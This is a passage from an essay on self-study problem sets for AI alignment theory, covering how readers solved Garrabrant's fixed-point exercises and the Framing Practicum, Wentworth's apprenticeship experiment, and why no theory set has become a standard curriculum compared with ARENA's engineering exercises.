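A solver called seed wrote a proper quine. In the next problem, seed used a Python tool that looks up a function's source code. In the one after that, the diagonal lemma, seed defined a sentence ψ by a formula containing ψ's own code number. A later reader explained that this is circular because the number doesn't exist until the sentence is complete. A quine avoids this difficulty by storing a template and filling it in. Seed didn't carry that idea over from two problems earlier, even though the set was designed to make the connection.

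Commenters sometimes corrected readers' mistakes, as a teacher would. One reader thought they had found a counterexample to the problem about continuous functions into a circle. They took the real line as X and defined g(x)(y) as a rotation by x + y, which reaches every point of the circle. Someone replied that g has to reach every function, not just every point. This g reaches only functions that rotate at a steady rate as y increases, so it misses the constant functions, for instance. The reader saw the mistake at once.

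Other mistakes went uncorrected. Two of the six answers to the question about weak contractions are wrong. One is the digit shift described earlier. In the other, the space is a stack of parallel lines, and the function moves every point up to the next line and a little sideways. It has no fixed point, but two points on the first line end up as far apart as they started, so it isn't a weak contraction.

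Because Gödel's second theorem was misplaced, one reader also spent a while trying, without success, to prove it without the facts about provability. The reader correctly pointed out in a post that nothing up to that point distinguished Peano arithmetic from a much weaker theory, for which the known proof is completely different.

Hoagy published solutions to the topological set on a personal site and was unusually frank about their gaps. The S-shaped curves described earlier are Hoagy's answer to Problem 8. In Problem 5, a continuous function sends a triangle to a disc divided into three coloured sectors, and the task is to show that it sends some point to the centre. Hoagy found ever smaller three-coloured triangles and took the point in the middle of each, but admitted that more work was needed to show where the function sends these points. Following the triangles' corners instead would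 have completed the proof by the usual limiting argument, because only the centre of the disc borders all three colours. Hoagy's proofs of the next two problems, including Brouwer's theorem, depend on this step.

### What the best solvers got out of it

One person worked on the diagonal set twice. The first time, they stopped after the quine. When they returned, they started from the beginning and noticed that the early problems become easy if you write down the property you want. For Cantor's theorem, you want a set A that differs from f(x) for every x, so for each x some y must belong to exactly one of A and f(x). The simplest candidate for y is x itself, which gives the set in Cantor's proof. With the same approach, they solved two more problems almost immediately and most of a third.

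This is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison in the comments, and it shows improvement. But the problems were the same both times, so it isn't evidence that the skill transfers to different kinds of tasks.

Judging by the style, a different solver worked through all three sets and finished about 30 of the 36 problems. Their notes on Gödel's second theorem describe repeatedly "proving" that Peano arithmetic proves its own inconsistency, until they realised that they had been using P → □P as if arithmetic could prove it for every sentence P. The correct rule is that *if* arithmetic proves P, then it also proves □P. Confusing the two amounts to assuming that arithmetic can prove every truth. The exercise made this beginner discover the distinction by running into a contradiction, rather than just reading about it in a textbook.

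The same solver invented extra problems. One was to construct a fixed-point combinator, which is a function Y for which Y(f) = f(Y(f)). In the proof of Lawvere's theorem, g turns elements of S into functions. In a language where everything is already a function, g can simply leave its input alone, and the proof then gives

h(x) = f(x(x)) and Y(f) = h(h)

Garrabrant's discussion post presents this construction as the core of the diagonal set. The solver was pleased to finally learn where the formula came from. They also preferred the coloured-triangle proof of Brouwer's theorem to the usual one, but were sceptical that any of it would be useful for alignment.

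Some readers went beyond what Garrabrant asked. One found a stronger version of the two-dimensional Sperner's lemma, which says that three-coloured triangles whose colours run one way round always outnumber those whose colours run the other way by exactly one. Their total is therefore odd. The reader used calculus but called it unnecessary, and the result can be proved without it by giving each small triangle a score. Going clockwise, a side counts ⅓ if it runs from red to green, green to blue or blue to red, −⅓ if it runs in the reverse direction, and 0 if its ends match. A three-coloured triangle scores 1 or −1, depending on which way round its colours run, and all the others score 0. When the scores are added up, the sides inside the large triangle cancel, because each is counted once in each direction. Only the outer sides remain, and they add up to 1. Another reader extended this result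 to every dimension.

Proving a stronger theorem than the exercise asks for is close to what researchers do. But the readers who used Green's theorem to solve a puzzle about coloured dots were not beginners.

### The audience for the framing exercises

The framing challenges need no mathematics and take half an hour at most, so one might expect more people to do them. The first did well:

| *Framing Practicum* post | Place in the sequence | Responses |
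|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | 1st | 22 answers |
| Comparative advantage | 8th | 7 comments |
| Semistable equilibrium | 9th | 18 comments |
| General factor | 10th | 9 comments |

The later posts drew far fewer people than the first, though participation didn't fall steadily from one post to the next. The *Framing Practicum* post on semistable equilibrium drew 18 comments, but they came from only five people, so the count doesn't indicate a revival. Four of the five gave three examples each, as the challenge asked. Two of these were the post's author and Wentworth, who had founded the series. Of the two outside solvers, one had just discovered the sequence and loved it, and the other was new to LessWrong.

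The 22 answers to the first challenge came from 21 people, since DirectedEvolution answered twice. About a third went on to the bonus exercise for at least one example. The others practised noticing the pattern but did not, at least in public, practise asking the questions that make it useful.

Already knowing the concept well didn't necessarily make the challenge easy. A reader called brummli had to avoid physics and markets to feel that they were finding examples and not just remembering them. Wentworth counted this in the exercise's favour.

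DirectedEvolution is the clearest case of someone who continued after the first exercise. After answering the first challenge, DirectedEvolution joined the discussion of dynamic equilibrium, where the miscounted blood cells came up, and then wrote the post on semistable equilibrium. That post turned a concept from a differential equations textbook into an exercise for strangers, which takes more understanding than answering one. Eziz also wrote several posts, but he had a teacher.

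### Wentworth's apprentice

In 2021 Wentworth set out to train one person. *The Apprentice Experiment*, which Wentworth wrote three weeks into the plan, gives three reasons to think it would work.

Wentworth believed that problems nobody understands have something in common, whatever their field. Specialised knowledge is very useful in a field with an established paradigm. But if it were enough to solve a preparadigmatic problem, specialists would already have solved it, so general skills should matter more.

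The next reason was that needing more skills makes selection harder much faster than it makes teaching harder. Suppose a researcher needs six skills, and one person in ten has each of them, independently of the others. Only one person in a million has all six, so an employer who relies on selection has little hope of finding one. But teaching six skills should take only about six times as long as teaching one, provided that learning one doesn't interfere with learning another.

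Finally, Wentworth thought that experts have many skills they can't explain and may not even notice. An apprentice who watches, tries and gets corrected every day might pick them up anyway.

Wentworth had planned to advertise, screen applicants for basic technical skills and compatible personalities, and then choose one at random. Picking an obvious star would have ruined the experiment, because that person might have succeeded without training. Before Wentworth could advertise, Aysajan Eziz posted on LessWrong asking whether anyone wanted an apprentice. Eziz taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research. He wanted to do original research in AI but had nobody to guide him. Wentworth considered Eziz's résumé typical enough, and thought his boldness in asking publicly was only a minor problem for anyone trying to repeat the experiment.

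The plan was to spend a few months on hard problems outside alignment, because alignment gives researchers so little feedback that it is hard to practise on. To find ten or twenty problems for Eziz, the two of them asked questions such as what magic powers he would like to have. He was also to read through lists of unsolved problems and the whole course catalogue of MIT or Caltech. Eziz looked for systems other than probability that satisfy the assumptions behind Cox's theorem, a standard justification for Bayes' rule. The two also modelled a change in India's farm subsidies and did writing exercises.

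Wentworth chose no outcome to measure, reasoning that success would be "quite obvious" if the experiment went as well as hoped, and that a proxy might miss what mattered. I think most experimenters would agree that this was a mistake, because it left no way to tell a modest success from a failure.

When a reader later asked how the apprenticeship had gone, Wentworth replied that the practice loop on other hard problems never "really properly got going". In the reply, Wentworth doesn't explain why the apprenticeship ended but lists what should have been different. Eziz had too much freedom to pick problems, and Wentworth should have assigned them, especially at the start. They also spent a lot of time early on discussing how to choose a problem, which should have come later. The framing exercises should have come after Eziz had practised thinking of concrete examples. After working with the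 MATS teams as well, Wentworth concluded that about three people working full-time in one room focus much better than a single apprentice.

One complaint about the fixed-point exercises is that they give no practice in choosing problems. Wentworth tried teaching that skill first, and it went badly. He had only one apprentice, and the apprenticeship differed from MATS in so many ways that nobody can tell which differences mattered. But the result suggests that a course could reasonably begin with assigned problems, as Garrabrant's sets do, and have students choose their own later.

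The apprenticeship had a clearer effect on Wentworth's teaching. The idea for the *Framing Practicum* came from daily conversations with Eziz. Wentworth tried about half of the exercises in *MATS Models* on him first, and designed others to fix difficulties that came up in their work together.

### From solver to researcher

Some solvers went into alignment research. Hoagy Cunningham, who wrote up the topological solutions, led a 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable features inside language models. Ulisse Mini, who answered the first framing challenge with an example about image classifiers, co-authored a paper that year on steering language models by altering their internal activations. Both papers are experimental, and neither depends on a fixed-point theorem or on spotting a stable equilibrium. If the exercises helped, they helped indirectly, perhaps by building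 confidence or a habit of working things out in public.

It is at least as likely that an interest in alignment led these people both to the exercises and to the research. Three others, Alex Turner (TurnTrout), Adam Shimi and Daniel Kokotajlo, responded to the first framing challenge but were already writing about AI safety when it appeared. A count of the alignment researchers among the solvers would mostly reflect who reads LessWrong.

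In the comments under Garrabrant's introduction, someone asked how long a decent programmer studying two hours a day would need to understand a technical MIRI paper. Another reader replied that they had been in a similar position at the start of the year and could now work through logical induction. The reply seems to date from the exercises' first weeks, so nearly all of that progress probably came before the exercises existed.

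People continued to recommend, or at least mention, the sets. For example, a December 2022 post about self-study for alignment research links to *Fixed Point Exercises*, which Garrabrant had published four years earlier.

Nobody seems to have tested solvers before and after any of the self-study sets, or compared them with people who spent the same hours on a textbook. A small trial of the framing exercises would need few resources. Volunteers could sort unlabelled systems by the frame that fits each one, spend a few evenings either doing the exercises or reading worked examples, and then sort a new set.

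## Why has no set become a standard curriculum?

A problem set counts as standard here if several programmes assign it and researchers assume that newcomers have done it. None of the theory sets meets either condition. The lack of a controlled trial can't explain why they haven't spread, because teachers rarely wait for one before they adopt a problem set.

No programme seems to have assigned Garrabrant's exercises since AISFP participants tested them. Wentworth used framing exercises in workshops at MATS, and Hebbar used the 2022 problems to choose applicants for one MATS stream. Iliad teaches its own sheets, which Dovetail has put on a reading list. Iliad asks applicants for mathematical expertise, not for experience with any earlier set, and the ALTER course wrote its own entry questions.

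General introductions don't include theory problems, which is unsurprising because they are for a broad audience. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour course, consists of reading, writing and group discussion. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with no work outside the meetings. More surprisingly, AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory near Prague in spring 2026, apparently didn't use any either. Its mentors included Richard Ngo, who wrote one of the sets, and Vanessa Kosoy, whose theory is the subject of another. The organisers' retrospective, *AFFINE*, describes talks, whiteboard discussions and participants tutoring each other, but no problem sets.

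Alignment engineering has a curriculum that is much closer to standard. ARENA publishes its coding exercises, and other programmes have built courses on them. The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp spent five weeks on them remotely before a week of research projects. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* included some of them in a two-week course in 2025. An events list, the *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*, describes a three-week bootcamp in New York in July 2026 that follows ARENA's curriculum. Even Iliad let its students do ARENA's reinforcement learning day instead of its own sheet. A good explanation of why the theory sets haven't spread should therefore not apply equally well to ARENA.

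### Disagreement about what to teach

Researchers will have trouble agreeing on how to practise for alignment while they disagree about what the problem is. AFFINE's organisers think researchers still can't state the core problems of alignment satisfactorily. In their view, researchers reliably solve problems they already have a formalism for, but find new formalisms far too slowly. If so, a month of fixed-point proofs may train newcomers in the wrong formalism.

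MIRI's changing interests fit this explanation. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), two years after Garrabrant published the exercises, MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's own Cartesian frames as its most interesting public work of the year. Older models assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment, whereas in Cartesian frames the boundary depends on how a person divides up the situation. The fixed-point exercises would have only partly prepared someone for either theory, and Diffractor soon had to write a new problem sheet for infra-Bayesianism.

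But researchers can disagree about the frontier and still share some basics. Both Iliad and BlueDot's unit on agent foundations cover AIXI and logical induction. Critics of a theory also need to know it. The retrospective's composite account of a day at AFFINE includes a talk on what is wrong with expected utility theory, and that talk would make little sense to someone who had never studied the theory.

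Engineers also disagree about which experiments matter, and ARENA deals with this by covering several kinds. But nearly everyone who experiments on language models has to know how to train one, run it and inspect its internals, whatever they hope to find. Agent foundations has no tool that so many of its projects need. Work on trust between agents needs Löb's theorem, but someone studying abstraction may never use it. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable explanation for why no set covers the whole field, but a weaker one for why no programme assigns a short set on the shared basics.

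### Exercises without an answer key

A programme may be reluctant to require work that it can't mark. *TASTE* found that experienced researchers often disagree about the overall quality of a research proposal. An essay on CIRL or a plan for a diamond-maximising AI would probably be no easier to grade.

This can't be why the fixed-point exercises failed to spread, since nearly all of them have definite answers. The infra-Bayesian sheet even has published solutions, and it hasn't become standard either.

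Some courses include conceptual exercises even though they have no answer key. ARENA has one on threat modelling, which means working out how an AI could cause harm and what to test for. The Finnish bootcamp extended it into a two-hour writing workshop. Participants wrote a story in which AI causes a disaster, commented on each other's stories and revised their own. They then looked for actions in the story that could have helped, and defined one to three properties of the AI that people could have measured to get an earlier warning. There is no correct story, but a reader can judge whether the proposed measurement would have given any warning in the one the participant wrote. The organisers reported good feedback, although some participants wanted more interaction.

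For people who study alone, authors could write sample answers, which don't require the whole field to agree with them.

### Competition from ordinary textbooks

A student can learn Brouwer's theorem in a topology course, with a teacher and marked homework, and logic courses set Löb's theorem as an ordinary problem. Iliad prefers applicants who already have this sort of training, so it has little reason to begin with Garrabrant's exercises. Ordinary courses already teach this material, which is probably the simplest explanation for why the exercises are neglected. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because no programme seems to have given this as a reason for leaving them out.

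The same objection applies to ARENA, since people can learn about neural networks and reinforcement learning in plenty of other places. ARENA asked participants in its January 2026 course how long they would have needed to learn the material on their own. Their average estimate was 9.4 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching. The estimate may be too high, because they had just taken the course and rated it 9.7 out of 10 for enjoyment, but even half the saving would be valuable.

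A curriculum saves time partly by leaving out material learners can skip, and Garrabrant's exercises do this too. Someone who took a full course in each of the five subfields would learn a lot that has no obvious use in agent foundations. The existence of textbooks also doesn't explain why nobody has produced a standard set on choosing definitions or finding flaws in an alignment proposal, because few mathematics textbooks teach either skill.

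### What became of AISFP and MIRI's team

Exercises also need people to teach, correct and recommend them. The fixed-point exercises had such people at first. MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, ran AISFP as a free summer retreat. One announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open*, advertised 18 days of training in making progress on alignment.

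In August 2019, the first summer after Garrabrant published the exercises, MIRI and CFAR held a 16-day retreat called the MIRI Summer Fellows Program. MIRI (2019) called it the fifth annual one, apparently counting the AISFP years. According to CFAR's *August Newsletter*, 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers attended. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* lists classes in reasoning, an overview of MIRI's perspective and several days of research on open questions. One aim of the retreat was to develop the kind of thinker "who can locate a good question", a skill the fixed-point exercises don't teach.

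This seems to have been the last of the retreats, and neither organisation appears to have explained why. The pandemic is an obvious possible cause. MIRI moved most of its operations to rural areas in March 2020. Its four-day workshops for programmers stopped at about the same time, and it had no more of them planned as of 2023, according to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*. But MIRI was also rethinking its research in 2020, so it may not have known what to train people for.

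Agent foundations had stopped being MIRI's main focus before Garrabrant published the exercises. MIRI later wrote that this focus began in 2013 and that it shifted to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. In the new research, MIRI sought foundations for AI that would not depend on the usual methods of machine learning, and it kept most of the work private. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed".

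In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said that its top priority was now public communication and policy. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected its kind of work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group, but decided against both.

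The researchers continued without an institution. A commenter who was helping them find a new home reported that most would probably get one, but that they hadn't yet settled on a leadership structure or a shared agenda. In August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the search for grants and jobs had not yet produced any funding. Demski planned to continue working on tiling agents, and more openly, because secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets.

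A team in this position was unlikely to maintain a syllabus. But the breakup can be at most part of the explanation, because it came more than five years after Garrabrant published the exercises, which is plenty of time for a useful set to catch on. Fixed-point theorems also don't go out of date. ARENA's curriculum is harder to keep current, since its outline for October 2026 includes newer training methods and an introduction to AI control that its summary of the January course doesn't list.

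The end of the retreats probably did more damage. The Finnish bootcamp's teacher, Vili, had first been a student at ARENA. A yearly retreat that taught the fixed-point exercises might have produced similar teachers, but it would have had only one summer to do so.

### The Sequences exercises of 2011

LessWrong's users had already tried to write a large set of exercises without an institution behind it. In *Open Thread, April 2011* (2011), a user called folkTheory proposed writing exercises that would let readers test their understanding of the Sequences, the long series of essays on reasoning, mostly by Yudkowsky, around which the site grew up. A volunteer liked the idea but feared it would be another good idea on the site that "then doesn't get done". The volunteer promised in a comment to write an exercise within two weeks of seeing folkTheory's first one, and asked readers to vote the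 comment down to −10 if the promise was broken.

The project had sensible rules, which LessWrong Wiki's *Sequence Post Exercises* preserves. Authors claimed an essay on a shared page so that two people wouldn't write the same exercise, and they could get volunteers to test their drafts. Exercises could rely only on material a first-time reader would already have reached. Authors had to post answers, and if a question had no single correct answer, they had to give their own. Many later alignment exercises would have been better if their authors had followed this last rule.

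The launch post, *Sequence Posts Exercises* (2011), set the goal of eventually covering all of the Sequences. At least two people had drafts, one on "Belief in Belief" and one on "Words as Hidden Inferences", and several promised to post exercises by 17 April. Much of the discussion under the post is about who had received which draft by email. The project seems to have fallen far short of its goal.

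One reader wrote that the hard part of calculating an integral is realising which technique to use, and that they had the same trouble remembering to apply an idea from the Sequences in daily life. Wentworth tried to solve this problem ten years later. Another reader suggested linking each technique to a cue, such as a word or a feeling. So the project had a need to meet, willing authors and a policy on answers, but unlike ARENA, it had no class starting on a fixed date whose teachers needed the exercises to be ready.

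### Rewards for finished research

Most people who want to enter the field eventually need a job, a grant or a place in a programme. AFFINE's organisers argue that status and funding go to work that outsiders can easily recognise as progress, and that most programmes expect such work within months. The quickest way to produce it is to work on a problem as somebody else has formulated it. A solved exercise helps an application even less, because the answer is already known.

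Interviews with participants in AI Safety Camp, where teams spend about a hundred hours on a research project, give this some support. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* reports that the interviewer, an independent alignment researcher, had expected about 15% of the camp's value to come from learning. After the interviews, the interviewer attributed 35% to participants finding out whether research suited them and 30% to showing others what they could do. These numbers are one person's impressions. The interviewer also observed that a short, fixed-length programme favours projects that resemble engineering, because conceptual work involves a lot of unpredictable floundering.

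AFFINE's participants found it hard to stop thinking about output even when the organisers told them nobody would judge them on it. According to one participant, the organisers held a compulsory meeting halfway through to tell everyone they were focusing far too much on producing visible results.

About 370 people applied for ARENA's 30 places in January 2026, even though the course consists mostly of exercises with known answers, with a small research project only in the final week. At the end, 28 of the 29 participants were applying for full-time technical safety jobs, or planned to. Applicants evidently don't mind spending a month on solved problems if they expect the skills, or the name of the course, to help them get hired. ARENA can point to alumni at MATS and several AI safety organisations, but there is no comparable evidence that proving Kakutani's theorem at home helps someone get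 a job.

AFFINE is also a partial test of this explanation. The seminar worked hard to remove the pressure to publish, so if that pressure were all that kept problem sets out of theory programmes, AFFINE would be a good place to find them. Its organisers instead wanted participants to hold the whole alignment problem in mind and look for better ways to state it. They concluded that the next seminar should have fewer scheduled activities and more time at the whiteboard. Some theorists don't think exercises are the best use of a month.

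### The move to language models

Language models gave alignment researchers something to experiment on, and many newcomers followed. ARENA received about 370 applications, while Iliad received 40 for its first Intensive. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200 to ARENA, which had also received one in 2024. ARENA's January course had a programme lead, an operations lead, a head teaching assistant and five others who took turns.

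Other programmes benefit from this investment. Vili and Dmitrii, who organised the Finnish bootcamp, write in *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* that they decided on 13 May to run it and started on 16 June, though both had other commitments. They used ARENA's exercises and its system for giving students access to powerful computers, with help from the system's maintainer. The main costs of the six-week course for 12 people came to about €9,300, excluding travel support and small salaries. They underestimated the work and don't recommend such a rush, but they could hardly have run the course without a ready-made curriculum.

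The shift in interest explains why theory has fewer students and less money, but not why the remaining students have no common problem set, since a small subject can have one. AIXI is a narrow topic even within agent foundations, but it has a textbook with exercises, which Iliad adapted for its own course. Somebody else had already put the textbook's material in order and tested it on students, as with the ARENA material that the Finnish organisers used.

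### AI systems as markers

Many mistakes in the posted solutions to the fixed-point exercises went uncorrected because no knowledgeable person happened to read them. AI systems that can check proofs might fill this gap. Some evidence from teaching comes from the Finnish bootcamp, whose participants lived in time zones from East Asia to the west coast of the United States. Vili was available for only three or four hours a day, but the organisers report that language models had become good enough to give people significant help.

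That help was mostly with programming, where a student can run the code and see whether it works. Nobody seems to have published a comparable account of students using AI to check proofs in alignment theory. This would be easy to try with Garrabrant's exercises, because the comments already contain wrong solutions for an AI to find.

Better marking would help people who study alone, but it probably wouldn't turn any set into a standard curriculum. The infra-Bayesian exercises have had complete solutions for years, and no programme has adopted them. The conceptual exercises need markers most, but in *TASTE* the best AI models did little better than chance at matching experts' preferences.

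AI could also reduce the demand for mathematical exercises. AFFINE's organisers want to train people to find the right questions, because they expect AI to improve more slowly at this than at well-defined problems. They quote Demski as saying that Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" for making continued progress. A student might reasonably wonder why they should spend a week on a proof that a model can produce in minutes. Part of the reason is that, as the organisers warn, it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work that you couldn't do yourself. Someone who has never proved a theorem about agents would find it hard to notice that an AI has proved one about the wrong definition.

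### Could Iliad's materials become the standard?

Iliad's course materials have most of what the earlier sets lacked, including an organisation that teaches them several times a year and plans to keep revising them. Since each module takes a day, another programme could use one without adopting the whole course. ARENA's curriculum spread in a similar way. Oxford fitted some of it into two weeks, and New York used the parts on interpretability and reinforcement learning.

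The biggest obstacle may be Iliad's breadth. Iliad has far more material than fits into a month and intends to vary the content from one Intensive to the next. This lets the organisers accommodate researchers who disagree about what matters, but mentors can't assume that a graduate has studied any particular topic, such as Löb's theorem. If the organisers could agree on a short list of modules for every cohort to complete, that would solve the problem.

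Teachers are also scarce. A team of specialists wrote the materials, each in their own area, and few people could teach everything from steganography to logical induction. Iliad's graduates could eventually take the modules elsewhere, as Vili did with ARENA's, but the first cohort had only 16 students. The London course is also expensive to copy, since stipends alone came to $80,000 for that cohort, roughly seven times the Finnish bootcamp's main costs. A remote version without stipends would be much cheaper, and about half of the Finnish participants managed to study part-time.

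Finally, other theorists may prefer to write their own problem sets. According to AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, the seminar's organisers were drafting learning materials in consultation with experts. They could hardly have used Iliad's materials, because the seminar began on 28 April and Iliad planned to release them in early May. They will be able to consider them for AFFINE's second seminar, scheduled for January. The organisers want a more deliberate curriculum for it, beginning with the hard problems and the obvious failings of current models. Iliad's exercise on reward learning and the disputed coherence argument would both suit that purpose.
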